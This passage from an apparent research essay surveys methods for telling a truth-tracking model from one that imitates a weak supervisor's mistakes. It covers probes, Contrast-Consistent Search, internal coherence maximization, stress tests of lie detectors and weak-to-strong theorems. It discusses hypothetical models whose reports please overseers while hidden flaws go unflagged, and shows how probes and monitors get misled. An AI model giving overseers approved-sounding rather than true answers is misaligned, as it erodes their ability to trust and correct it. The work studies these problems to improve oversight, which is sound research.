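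Actual training surely favours some solutions over others, because it starts from a particular pretrained network and changes it in small steps. But developers do not know whether this bias favours the truth-tracking student. It might if truth-tracking is the simpler solution, but whether it is simpler is a separate question with its own evidence.

Developers can also try to create a bias. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) include a description of the evaluator in each training prompt. After training, they describe a better evaluator than any described in training. In one experiment, a model had to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition was correct. Each prompt stated how suggestible the evaluator was, meaning how much reward the model would get for agreeing with a wrong answer. When told after training that the evaluator was not suggestible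 at all, the model accepted 21.6 percent of wrong answers, compared with 47.9 percent for a model trained without the descriptions.

This is some evidence that developers can influence which solution training finds, but three of the nine training runs did not produce the effect. The task was also easier than the one developers would face with hidden flaws. Rejecting a wrong answer always earned a reward of 1, while accepting it earned between 0.5 and 1.5 depending on the evaluator, so training already rewarded the truth more when the evaluator was less suggestible. Developers cannot supply rewards like these if no available evaluator can detect hidden flaws, and a model told to satisfy an ideal evaluator might then only simulate a somewhat more careful engineer.

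### What probes find in a model's activations

The direct translator and the human simulator compute their answers differently even when their answers match, so the selector could try to tell them apart by their activations. The usual tool is a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to predict something, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's activations.

Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this idea in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned models of up to 12 billion parameters to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to make systematic errors when "Bob" appeared. In the addition task, for instance, Bob's rule was to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high. They then trained probes on Alice's easy questions, which a person could label correctly, and tested them on Bob's hard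 ones.

They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The best probe reached 0.79 on Bob's hard questions. For comparison, a probe trained on Bob's wrong labels reached 0.53 and one trained on ground truth reached 0.87, so the best probe recovered about 75 percent of the gap between them. The models still represented the right answers even though they had been trained to give wrong ones for Bob.

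More recent work has found the same gap between a model's answers and its activations. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a model that answered yes to every question in a logic test, so its accuracy was exactly 50 percent. A probe trained only on other logical structures separated valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.96. The model's preference for "yes" over "no", measured from its output scores, reached 0.887, so the selector could have found most of the hidden information without access to the activations.

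These results support the idea that pretrained models contain knowledge they don't report, but they don't show which student tracks the truth and which imitates the supervisor. Finding the right answer in a student's activations doesn't show that the student's output depends on it. Mallen and colleagues' models had the right answer in their activations while giving Bob's wrong one, and an imitating student could do the same.

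Linear probes can also detect something unrelated to the property researchers are looking for. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) reports a probe that distinguished three supposedly different kinds of reasoning with 100 percent accuracy. Differences in task format explained all of the probe's success, and the model's reasoning did not vary between the three.

### When a student represents both answers

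A student may well represent both the truth and the supervisor's view. Mallen and colleagues also trained probes on Bob's labels in Bob's prompts and applied them to Alice's prompts, where the models answered correctly. These probes did not switch to following the models' output, which suggests that the models still represented Bob's answers while giving Alice's. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) studies models that play characters from past eras. A probe that separates the falsehoods people of an era believed from those they did not believe is nearly orthogonal to the truth probe, so the model appears to represent what people believed separately from what is true.

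Suppose a student has one internal signal for whether code works and another for whether the engineer would approve it. The selector trains a probe on programs that people have labelled correctly. Both signals match every label, so the selector cannot tell from the labels which one the probe has found. Theorem 5.2 describes the same problem, with a student in place of the probe.

Mallen and colleagues noticed this ambiguity in their own experiment. A probe trained on Alice's questions could learn to find either the correct answer or "what the model will output", since the two are the same for Alice. Probes on the middle layers usually found the correct answer, while those on later layers sometimes copied the output. The researchers recommend using an earlier layer, but they needed the correct answers to Bob's questions to see that earlier layers worked better. A selector who follows their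 advice on a new task assumes that the pattern will hold there.

Validating a probe on a model's known beliefs has the same problem. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's default belief as the answer its ordinary assistant persona gives consistently when it has no incentive to lie. The tests measure whether probes can recover that belief while the model plays a character who contradicts it, and they exclude questions the assistant gets wrong. This suits testing lie detectors. For the selector, though, a probe that passed could be tracking either the truth or the assistant's usual answer, because the two match on every test question.

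The weak labels should help the selector locate one of the two signals, the one for the engineer's approval. The selector can collect the engineer's verdicts on hard programs and train a probe to predict them. Any remaining signal that fits the checked programs but contradicts the engineer on hard ones might be the truth, or something else that happened to match the truth on the easy programs.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) show in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* that this can happen with trusted labels. They trained one probe on correctly labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it and several other methods to judge whether political statements from a fact-checking website were factually correct. For every method except one kind of ensemble, the answers matched the statements' political leaning better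 than their accuracy. In another test, the prompt showed a character agreeing with a random one of two solutions to a mathematics problem. This lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, apparently because a character's agreement is more prominent in the model's activations than correctness.

The number-comparison probe did better at detecting malicious computer commands, with an AUROC of 0.87 on a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 on an 8-billion-parameter one. Canavan and colleagues could tell the successes from the failures because they had ground truth for the test sets. They warn that without it, a method's failure may go unnoticed until it causes serious harm.

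The selector could also change a signal inside the model and see whether the answer changes. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (2026) uses such interventions because different beliefs can lead to the same behaviour, and because its probes could not show whether the beliefs they found affected the model's predictions. If a student's answer changed whenever the selector altered the engineer-approval signal, that would be good evidence of imitation. If the answer depended on the other signal instead, the selector would know that the student was not simply imitating, but would still need a reason to think that the other signal was the truth.

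When there is only one student, its activations can at least reveal a conflict between two signals. Mallen and colleagues built a detector that learned what activations normally look like on Alice's easy questions and flagged unusual ones. It distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's hard questions with an AUROC of up to 0.95. A similar detector might flag programs with hidden flaws, because the signals for "works" and "the engineer would approve" agree on every training program and first differ on these. But a truth-tracking student that represents both signals would have the same conflict, so the detector would flag these programs in either student.

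## Choosing the more consistent student

A selector who cannot check individual answers can still check whether a student's answers are consistent with each other. Choosing the more consistent student assumes that true answers are consistent and that errors are not. True statements never contradict each other because they all describe the same world, so a contradiction among a student's answers proves that at least one is wrong. The assumption about errors is much less reliable, because mistakes that all follow one rule can also be consistent.

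### What a contradiction proves

The simplest check uses a claim and its negation. Suppose a selector asks a student whether each of 100 claims is true and, separately, whether its negation is true. If the student calls both true or both false, exactly one of the two answers is wrong, whether or not the claim is true. A student that contradicts itself on 20 pairs is therefore right on 20 of those 40 statements. On each of the other 80 pairs, it gets both answers right or both wrong. Its accuracy over all 200 statements is therefore between 10 and 90 percent.

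A student with no contradictions could score anything from 0 to 100 percent. Greater consistency raises the best possible score and lowers the worst by the same amount. To prefer the consistent student, the selector needs a separate reason to think that student's answers are mostly right.

When students judge which of two replies is better, the selector can present each pair twice, swapping the order the second time. A student that picks the first reply both times has contradicted itself. The selector can also look for preference cycles, in which a student prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. If the replies have a true ranking, at least one of those three judgements is wrong. Random guessing would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples, so a student with many cycles may be close to guessing.

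These checks can expose an imitating student when the supervisor contradicts itself in a predictable way. Suppose a rater prefers A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its style, and C to A because it is shorter. A student that copies the rater exactly will repeat this cycle. No ranking fits all three preferences, so the selector has good reason to reject the answer key that treats the supervisor as always right. But the selector can't tell from the cycle which of the three preferences is the mistake.

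Suppose the rater always prefers the longer reply. Length ranks all the replies in a single order, so a student that copies the rater exactly has no cycles in its preferences and gives the same verdict whichever reply comes first. A truth-tracking student that makes occasional errors would have a lower consistency score, and the selector would choose the copy. Students T and S could also tie on consistency if the supervisor misjudges the 200 long questions and their negations by the same rule.

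Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) describe a real supervisor of this kind in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. They showed five people pairs of blog posts and asked which post in each pair a man had written. The resulting labels were perfectly consistent, but only 60 percent of those on the test set were correct.

A student can be more consistent than the supervisor it imitates. If the supervisor's contradictions come from inattention, they have no pattern to learn, so the student would pick up only the systematic part of the supervisor's judgement, including the systematic mistakes.

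### Contrast-Consistent Search

Consistency can also guide a search for the truth inside a model. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) proposed Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. CCS trains a probe on a model's activations without labels. A selector could run CCS on the pretrained model and prefer the student whose answers best match the probe's.

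The method first turns each yes/no question into a *contrast pair*. For example, "Are cats mammals?" becomes "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The researcher then runs the model on each version and records its activations.

These activations differ in two obvious ways. One text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one is true and the other false. To remove the first difference, the researcher subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from each of them, then does the same for the "No" texts. This step, called *normalisation*, should preserve the difference between true and false if "Yes" is the right answer about half the time.

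A linear probe then converts each activation into a number between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the text is true. Write p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version. Training adjusts the probe to reduce the sum of two terms, averaged over all questions:

$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\right]^2, \qquad L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{p^+, p^-\}^2.$$

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a claim and its negation. A probe could achieve this by always giving 0.5, so the confidence term penalises pairs in which neither probability is close to 0. A probe could satisfy the confidence term alone by calling everything false.

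| p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

To answer a question, CCS averages p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and checks whether the result is above one half.

The first two rows of the table have opposite answers but the same loss. Swapping p⁺ and p⁻ for every question leaves the loss unchanged, so CCS can sort statements into two groups but does not determine which group is true. Burns, Ye and colleagues suggest a way to settle this without labels. If two statements fall in different groups, one is true and the other false, so "both are true" must be false. The group that contains this combined statement is the false one, provided the model handles "and" correctly.

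An easier solution in weak-to-strong training is to pick the direction that agrees with most of the weak labels, which works if the supervisor is right more often than wrong. But neither solution separates T from S, because both students agree with most of the weak labels, and a mistaken person can also use "and" correctly.

Burns, Ye and colleagues tested CCS on six models and ten datasets. They left one model out of the averages because it had trained on most of the datasets. Across the other five, CCS averaged 71.2 percent accuracy, compared with 67.2 percent for asking the models directly, with a correction for any bias towards one answer, and 83.7 percent for a probe trained on correct labels. They also put a series of absurd answers before the questions. This badly misled only one model, whose accuracy when asked directly fell from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, while the accuracy of CCS on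 that model went from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. However, correct answers in the same position had a similar effect, so it isn't clear that the model was imitating falsehoods.

These results support the claim that a probe can find correct answers without labels, but they're weaker evidence that consistency is the reason. The same paper also reports results for a simpler method, *principal component analysis* (PCA), which takes the difference between the two activations in each pair and finds the direction along which these differences vary most. PCA uses neither loss term and still averaged 70.1 percent. Most of the success seems to come from the contrast pairs and from how prominent truth is in the activations on these datasets.

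### Why any feature can pass the test

Burns, Ye and colleagues argued that few features in a language model besides truth are likely to satisfy these consistency properties. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss itself provides no support for this claim. Take any yes/no feature h of the questions, coded as 1 or 0. It could be whether the question has an even number of letters. Let the probe output p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. Then

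$$L_{\text{consistency}} = \left[h - (1 - (1 - h))\right]^2 = 0, \qquad L_{\text{confidence}} = \min\{h,\, 1 - h\}^2 = 0.$$

The probe's answer to every question is h, and the loss is zero, the lowest possible, whether h is student T's answer or the weak label that S copies.

Their second theorem covers imperfect probes. It uses a symmetric version of the confidence term, because the original favours low probabilities. Replacing both of a probe's probabilities for a question with one minus themselves changes its answer. For example, 0.9 and 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The sum still differs from 1 by 0.1, and the probability nearest to 0 or 1 is still 0.1 away from it, so neither term of the loss changes. Making this change on selected questions can therefore turn a probe into one that gives any chosen set of answers with exactly the same loss.

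As Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, the theorems show that such probes exist, but not that training will find them or that a linear probe can express them. A linear probe can only find features that the activations already represent in a suitable form. Truth might be the most prominent of these, depending on the model and the data.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this mainly with Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, by adding distractions to the prompts. In the first experiment, each prompt contained a film review and ended in either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random. PCA and many of the CCS probes detected the random word instead of the review's sentiment, and accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to chance, 50 percent.

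In the second experiment, the prompt described a character called Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, then gave her randomly chosen opinion of the review. The unsupervised methods predicted Alice's opinion and did poorly on the review's sentiment. With an instruction-tuned model, the researchers had to repeat Alice's opinion several times to get a similar result. They also point out that the probes may have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matched the one at the end of the prompt, rather than the opinion itself.

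The third experiment comes closest to the case of an imitating student. The task was to pick the topic of a text. In the prompt's examples, Alice answered correctly except when the topic was a company, where she gave the wrong answer because she disliked capitalism. She had not yet given an opinion on the text being classified. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted Alice's wrong answers on companies, while doing well on other topics. These probes differed from the rest only in their random starting values. PCA was mostly accurate even on companies, and the instruction-tuned model from the second experiment did not have this problem, so this failure is less general than the first two.

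The variation between starting values is itself a problem when choosing a student, because two CCS probes trained on the same activations could lead to different choices.

### Whether only a few features behave like truth

The loss could be too weak simply because it checks only negation. A stronger version might also check conjunctions, implications and arithmetic, which would eliminate "Banana" and "Shed". Levinstein and Herrmann made a broader objection in *Still no lie detector for language models* (2023). As Farquhar and colleagues summarise it, CCS sometimes learns features unrelated to truth, and consistency properties alone cannot guarantee that a method has found the truth. Adding more tests of logic would not solve this problem, because fiction, such as a good detective novel, may also contain no contradictions.

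Burns addressed this kind of objection in a 2022 forum post, *How "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme*. He argued that unsupervised methods scale better than supervised ones and might recover beliefs that go beyond human knowledge. In the version Farquhar and colleagues discuss, a model may contain other features that behave like truth, but so few that researchers could list them and identify the one that represents the model's own knowledge.

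The number of remaining candidates determines how much more information the selector needs. If a search left only eight, three yes/no answers could be enough to pick one, provided each answer eliminated half of those left. With thousands of candidates, a search that missed some would be a serious worry.

Farquhar and colleagues expect a model to have many truth-like features. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict text from the internet, and each set of beliefs may be largely consistent. Mallen and colleagues used probes to find both Alice's and Bob's answers in the same models, which suggests that models represent more than one point of view. But nobody in this exchange has counted the truth-like features in a model, so we don't know how many there are.

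I think the selector's problem is difficult even if Burns is right. Training on a supervisor's labels particularly encourages a student to represent what that supervisor would say, so even a very short list of candidates would probably include the supervisor's view. Consistency could then narrow the choice to T and S, which are the two options the selector started with.

### Internal coherence maximization

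Wen, Ankner and colleagues use a much richer kind of consistency. Their method, internal coherence maximization (ICM), searches for a set of labels that a pretrained model finds easy to predict from each other. It then fine-tunes the model on those labels. The score of a set of labels is

$$U = \alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i, \text{all the other labelled examples}) - I.$$

Here yᵢ is the label of example xᵢ, P is the probability the pretrained model assigns to that label given the other examples and their labels, and I counts simple contradictions, such as labelling two different answers to the same arithmetic problem true. The sum is called *mutual predictability*. It is high if the labels all reflect one concept that the model has learned, such as whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct. Mutual predictability would also be high if every example had the same label, but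 the contradiction term rules out this trivial solution.

Logical contradictions have little weight in this score. Wen, Ankner and colleagues start with α at 50, so with natural logarithms the score drops by almost 6 points when a single label's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.8. A contradictory pair lowers it by 2 points, because the formula for I counts each pair twice. Maximising U alone left many contradictions, so the algorithm also repairs them directly.

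Testing every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the algorithm builds one up step by step:

1. It gives random labels to a few examples, usually eight.
2. It picks another example, or returns to one it has already labelled, and gives it the label that the model finds most probable in view of the rest.
3. If the new label contradicts an old one, it tries the consistent combinations and keeps the one with the highest score.
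4. It accepts the change if U has risen. If U has fallen, it still accepts the change with a probability that shrinks over time, which helps it to escape from poor early choices.

A change that lowers U by 5, for instance, has a 61 percent chance of being accepted at the first step and about a 6 percent chance at the hundredth. The algorithm needed between two and four steps per example on average.

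The results were so good that the researchers checked whether they had trained on the correct labels by accident. They repeated the experiment on a copy of the data without labels, and one researcher reproduced the findings with separate code and a different model.

| Task | ICM | Trained on reference labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking mathematics solutions | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) | 67.0% |
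| Spotting common misconceptions | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) | 63.0% |
| Choosing the more helpful and harmless reply | 68.0% | 65.5% (one human label each) | 53.0% |
| Guessing which blog post a man wrote | 79.7% | 80.5% (correct labels) | not reported |

The last task is the most relevant to a selector. The human labels were consistent and mostly poor, yet by searching for coherence, ICM reached almost the same accuracy as training on correct labels. The third task is weaker evidence that such a search can go beyond human judgement, because its "correct" answers came from a majority vote of four people.

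Wen, Ankner and colleagues also used a version of ICM to train a reward model for an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. Another reward model scored the assistant about as high on average as one trained with human labels. The assistant did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding.

ICM has an advantage over CCS in telling truth from its negation, because the pretrained model has already learned the meanings of the words "True" and "False" in its input. On the misconceptions task, a run that started from entirely wrong labels lost only a moderate amount of accuracy.

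The researchers also designed a task on which they expected ICM to fail. They generated pairs of poems in which only one mentioned the sun, and always counted that one as better. They asked ICM only which poem was better, and its accuracy was no better than chance. A preference for the sun is coherent, but nothing connects it with the model's idea of a good poem. ICM finds the concept that the model most readily associates with the question, which is useful only if that concept is the intended one.

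Their ablations support this reading. Without the logical checks, ICM got only moderately worse on the misconceptions task, but on the reply-comparison task it nearly always gave every example the same label. The researchers regard mutual predictability as the main reason for ICM's success. ICM therefore relies less on the fact that truths cannot contradict each other than on the assumption that a pretrained model can predict correct labels more easily than any other set.

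That hope could fail for T and S. Suppose a selector scores both students' answers by mutual predictability. S's answers also follow a rule: they are correct on short questions and wrong on long ones. Given enough examples, a capable model could learn this rule and predict S's answers well. T would score higher only if consistently correct answers were easier for the model to predict.

### What pretraining contributes

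Theorists have begun to ask why coherence should lead to truth. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) treats methods of this kind as a single procedure and responds to the objection that they might settle on something coherent but false, such as a conspiracy theory. It argues that the procedure starts from a pretrained model, which already contains knowledge from its training data, and that most coherent falsehoods begin with a much lower score because they contradict that data.

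This defence is reasonable, but it relies on a different assumption, that the model's training text favours the truth over the supervisor's mistakes. Coherence adds no labels, so the information about what is true comes from that text. The assumption is plausible when the supervisor is a small model, since its mistakes are often specific to it. It is less plausible when the supervisors are people, because people wrote much of the text and may have made the same mistakes in it.

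The result on the misconceptions task is somewhat reassuring. Many people get its questions wrong, yet ICM came within about a point of training on correct labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues couldn't inspect the model's training data, so they can't rule out that it had seen the test. But when asked directly, the same model was right only about 60 percent of the time, which makes simple memorisation less likely. However, other people have publicly corrected these errors, and the training data would contain no such corrections for a flaw that no human has ever noticed.

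### Stress tests from 2026

Canavan and colleagues suspected that standard benchmarks make unsupervised methods look better than they are. These benchmarks usually have no feature more prominent than truth, contain about as many true statements as false ones, and include only questions that have an answer. The researchers built datasets that lack each of these properties.

They used two pretrained Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. The methods included CCS, PCA, the previous section's probe trained on easy number comparisons, and *bootstrapped prompting*, in which a model labels examples, then sees its own labels in the prompt and labels again over several rounds. They used bootstrapped prompting instead of ICM because earlier work had found that its labels were about as accurate and took much less compute to produce. They also tried combining the number-comparison probe's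 training with the CCS loss, and ensembles that pooled 128 or 256 probes.

**Prominent features.** Random endorsements from a professor character lowered most methods' accuracy in mathematics by more than 10 percentage points. Adding exclamation marks and other punctuation to one solution left most methods within 5 points of their original accuracy, and changing the tense shifted most by 2 points or less. The damage seems to depend on how prominent the distraction is. This is a problem for a selector, because a supervisor's opinion resembles the professor's endorsement more than it resembles a change of tense.

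The methods also tended to find the same feature whatever the prompt asked for. They sorted political statements by leaning instead of accuracy. When the researchers asked which comments from a news site were sexually explicit, every method except bootstrapped prompting produced labels that matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better.

Normalisation causes trouble when nearly every claim in the training set is true. Nearly all the "Yes" texts are then true and nearly all the "No" texts false, so subtracting each group's average removes the difference between true and false as well as the difference between "Yes" and "No". As expected, CCS and PCA did significantly worse when they trained only on correct mathematics solutions. But they did as well as usual or better when they trained only on incorrect ones, where the same problem should arise. The researchers call this surprising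 and do not explain it.

They found a clearer problem with sequences of computer commands, some of them malicious. When 99 or 100 percent of the training examples were safe, only the number-comparison probe exceeded an AUROC of 0.75, and only on the larger model. That probe never uses the unbalanced examples. A selector looking for rare hidden flaws would face similarly unbalanced data, since most programs would be sound.

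**Impossible questions.** The last dataset mixed mathematics solutions with political claims that have no objectively correct answer, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give high scores to correct solutions, low scores to incorrect ones and middling scores to the political claims. Canavan and colleagues measured this as

$$\text{relative confidence} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{variance of the mathematics scores}}{\text{variance of all scores, in an equal mixture}}.$$

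Relative confidence is close to 100 percent if the political scores are all near the average mathematics score, and 50 percent if the two sets of scores have the same distribution. Some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics, but none of the unsupervised or easy-to-hard methods reached a relative confidence of 60 percent. If the two averages are equal, 60 percent means the mathematics scores are only about 1.2 times as spread out as the political ones. In one example, CCS had mostly separated the mathematics from the politics. A selector therefore can't assume that a confident score means the question has an answer, or that the model knows it.

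None of the proposed remedies worked reliably, though ensembles and combined training helped in some tests. CCS implicitly assumes that knowledge is the most prominent feature left after normalisation removes the "Yes" and "No". *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) introduced cluster-norm to address the problem of prominent features directly, by grouping similar activations and normalising each group separately. Canavan and colleagues tried it on the mathematics problems with the professor's endorsement, but accuracy did not appreciably improve.

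These tests use some artificial datasets, particularly the mixture of mathematics and politics, and do not cover ICM itself, fine-tuning or weak-to-strong training. A fine-tuned student might be less affected by a professor's endorsement than a probe is.

### Where correct answers entered the experiments

Even these unsupervised probes relied partly on ground truth. Because the CCS loss doesn't distinguish truth from its negation, Burns, Ye and colleagues scored both directions on each test set and reported the better one. If they had reported the worse one each time, their average accuracy would have been 28.8 percent instead of 71.2. Canavan and colleagues also chose the direction that scored better against correct answers, and they took activations from the layer where CCS had worked best on the original mathematics problems. When Wen, Ankner and colleagues compared CCS with ICM, they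 used the best layer and the best direction for CCS.

These choices are reasonable in an experiment that tests whether a model's activations contain the truth. They also make the negative results more convincing, since the probes failed the stress tests despite this help. But a selector has to choose the layer and the direction without ground-truth labels. The weak labels can usually determine the direction, but they are a poor guide to the layer because the layer that fits them best may be the one that best represents the supervisor's mistakes.

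## Choosing the simpler student

A selector could also prefer the simplest student that fits the weak labels reasonably well. This assumes that a student can represent the truth more easily than it can represent the supervisor's mistakes. People who learn from a textbook full of misprints usually pick up the subject and ignore the misprints, because only the subject has a pattern. A supervisor's mistakes often have a pattern too, and if that pattern is simple enough, the selector may choose a student that has learned it.

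### Counting the bits

One measure of simplicity is *description length*, the number of binary digits (bits) it takes to write something down. Suppose student T's way of answering the 1,000 questions takes t bits. To get from T's answers to the weak labels, one must also record where the supervisor went wrong. If the 200 errors are random, an efficient code for this uses an average of

$$0.2\log_2\frac{1}{0.2} + 0.8\log_2\frac{1}{0.8} \approx 0.722$$

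bits per question, or 722 bits in all. Student S needs no such corrections, but only because it has 722 bits of exceptions built in. If the errors are instead the 200 longest questions, S needs just one extra rule, which reverses T's answer on any question above a certain length. Assume that this rule takes 50 bits.

| | Length of the student | Corrections | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| T, with either kind of error | t | 722 | t + 722 |
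| S, random errors | t + 722 | 0 | t + 722 |
| S, errors on the longest questions | t + 50 | 0 | t + 50 |

When the errors are random, the totals are equal and T is by far the simpler student. When the errors fall on the longest questions, S gives the shortest description of the weak labels, by 672 bits. Simplicity therefore favours the truth only when the supervisor's errors are hard to compress.

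Without its corrections, T is still 50 bits shorter than S, so a selector would choose T if it counted each bit of correction as less than about 7 percent of a bit. But at that weight, the selector would also reject a student for learning a genuine part of the task that took 60 bits and affected 200 questions. In World B, where the supervisor is always right, the length rule is a genuine part of the task.

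More labels make the problem worse. For a million questions with the same pattern, the corrections would take about 722,000 bits, while the length rule would still take 50. With enough data, even a very complicated rule for predicting the supervisor's mistakes takes fewer bits than the corrections.

### Why a strong learner might not copy a weak teacher

In the Bayesian form of this comparison, each extra bit of length halves a hypothesis's starting probability. T's rule therefore starts out 2⁵⁰ times more probable than S's. Each weak label then favours S by 0.722 bits on average, so S overtakes T after about 70 labels. On this account, a strong student that can model its supervisor should soon imitate it, but Burns and colleagues' students usually outperformed their supervisors.

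A possible explanation is that the student has no hypothesis that matches the supervisor, even if it has every hypothesis the supervisor has. For example, a supervisor might be undecided between the theory that a coin always lands heads and the theory that it always lands tails. If it guesses separately for each flip, its labels will be a random mixture of heads and tails. A student that knows only those two theories cannot fit this mixture, because it would need a third theory about the supervisor's indecision. Imitation may therefore take considerably more capability than the supervisor has, much as a computer must be faster than an old games console to emulate it.

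The example depends on the supervisor guessing separately for each label. A supervisor that picked one theory and used it for every label would produce all heads or all tails, which the student could easily match. A student that cannot predict individual mistakes may still learn their frequency and reproduce it. And a strong enough student will have the third theory, so the explanation stops working at some level of capability.

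Giving each weak label less influence would only delay the problem. At a tenth of the normal weight, S would overtake T after about 700 labels instead of 70. To prevent this, the combined weight of all the labels would have to stay below 50 bits, however many there were. To set this limit, the selector would need to know roughly how complicated the supervisor's mistakes are, and labels with so little weight might not teach the task.

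### When disagreement measures improvement

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that a student can improve on its supervisor because it is unable to fit the supervisor's mistakes. Their theory covers numerical predictions. They call the mean squared difference between the student's and the supervisor's predictions the *misfit*, and show that

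$$\text{student error} \le \text{supervisor error} - \text{misfit}.$$

The theorem assumes that error is mean squared error and that the student finds the function closest to the supervisor within a convex set, meaning one that contains every weighted average of its members. The set must also contain the true function. Training only the last linear layer of a frozen network satisfies the convexity condition.

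The proof uses a version of Pythagoras's theorem. The supervisor's predictions are a point outside the set, and the student is the nearest point inside it. The lines from the student to the supervisor and from the student to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees, so the squared distance from the supervisor to the truth is at least the sum of the other two squared distances.

A new example shows how a selector might use this. It uses the coin flips u, z and v, each +1 or −1. The supervisor predicts 2u + z + v. Four linear students learn from its predictions, and each can use only some of the flips.

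| Flips the student can use | Student's prediction | Misfit | Error if the truth is 2u | Error if the truth is 2u + z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u, z and v | 2u + z + v | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| u and z | 2u + z | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| u | 2u | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| z | z | 5 | 5 | 4 |

The first student copies the supervisor exactly, so the first row also gives the supervisor's error. If the truth is 2u, the first three students can represent it, and each one's error is exactly 2 minus its misfit. Misfit therefore ranks linear students perfectly without ground-truth labels, provided they share a supervisor and can all represent the truth. The best of these students is the one that disagrees with the supervisor most, contrary to the usual rule of preferring agreement with the weak labels.

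But the student that uses only z disagrees even more and is the worst of the four. If the truth is 2u + z, the student that uses only u is also too simple, and the best student uses both u and z. The selector has the same predictions and misfits in both cases, so the misfit shows how much of the supervisor's signal a student has left out, but not whether any of that signal was true.

Knowing the supervisor's error would settle this choice. If that error is 1, the student that uses only u would have an error of at most 1 − 2 = −1, which is impossible, so that student cannot represent the truth. Charikar and colleagues propose ranking students by supervisor error minus misfit, which is useful when the students have different supervisors. But computing that score requires correct answers to measure each supervisor's error.

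When the student cannot quite represent the truth, the theorem needs an extra term of order √ε, where ε is the lowest error a student could reach by training on correct answers. The term shrinks slowly, so an ε of 0.01 still adds on the order of 0.1. In Li and Cai's example, where the truth included a flip that the students could not use, Student 1 had the same misfit whether it was better or worse than its supervisor.

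Charikar and colleagues tested the score by predicting properties of molecules. They used one strong pretrained network and eight small supervisors of different widths for each of three datasets. On two datasets, the student with the best score was also the most accurate of the eight. On the third, the student with the best score had an error of about 5.0, while the most accurate student had 3.8. The average error was higher than the score in all 24 cases, which should never happen under the theorem without the extra terms. Some scores were even negative, which the researchers take as a sign that the extra terms matter. The score was useful for ranking these students but underestimated their error.

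The theorem doesn't cover yes/no questions, where a disagreement can simply be wrong.

### Mistakes that are expensive to copy

For classification, *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) assumes a student that usually gives similar inputs the same answer. If the supervisor labels two of three paraphrases of a question correctly, a student that answers all three alike can copy the wrong label only by contradicting the two correct ones, so the true answer fits the labels best. If the supervisor gets two of the three wrong, the wrong answer fits best.

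Their theorem generalises this example. It requires *expansion*, which roughly means that wrongly labelled inputs have many correctly labelled neighbours. Without expansion, the only guarantee is that a student's error is at most its disagreement with the weak labels plus the supervisor's error rate. Expansion reduces the second term, so the bound can fall below the supervisor's error rate.

Whether T has an advantage over S on the 200 long questions depends on their neighbours. Most paraphrases of a long question are also long, so the supervisor gets them wrong too, and S can answer them all the same way. Shorter versions would help T if the supervisor labelled them correctly and the student treated them as the same question.

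Lang and colleagues tested the theory on film reviews with a very crude supervisor that labelled reviews by comparing how often the words "incredible" and "horrible" appeared. The student was a linear classifier on top of a pretrained language model. The percentages below cover only reviews that the supervisor labelled, and the student's error is the highest from five training runs.

| | Expansion | Supervisor's error | Upper bound from the theory | Student's error |
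|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative reviews | 0.848 | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive reviews | 0.497 | 33% | 37% | 35% |

The theory correctly guaranteed that the student would do better than the supervisor on negative reviews. It gave no such guarantee for positive reviews, where the student did slightly worse. This result is encouraging, but it comes from a single small experiment.

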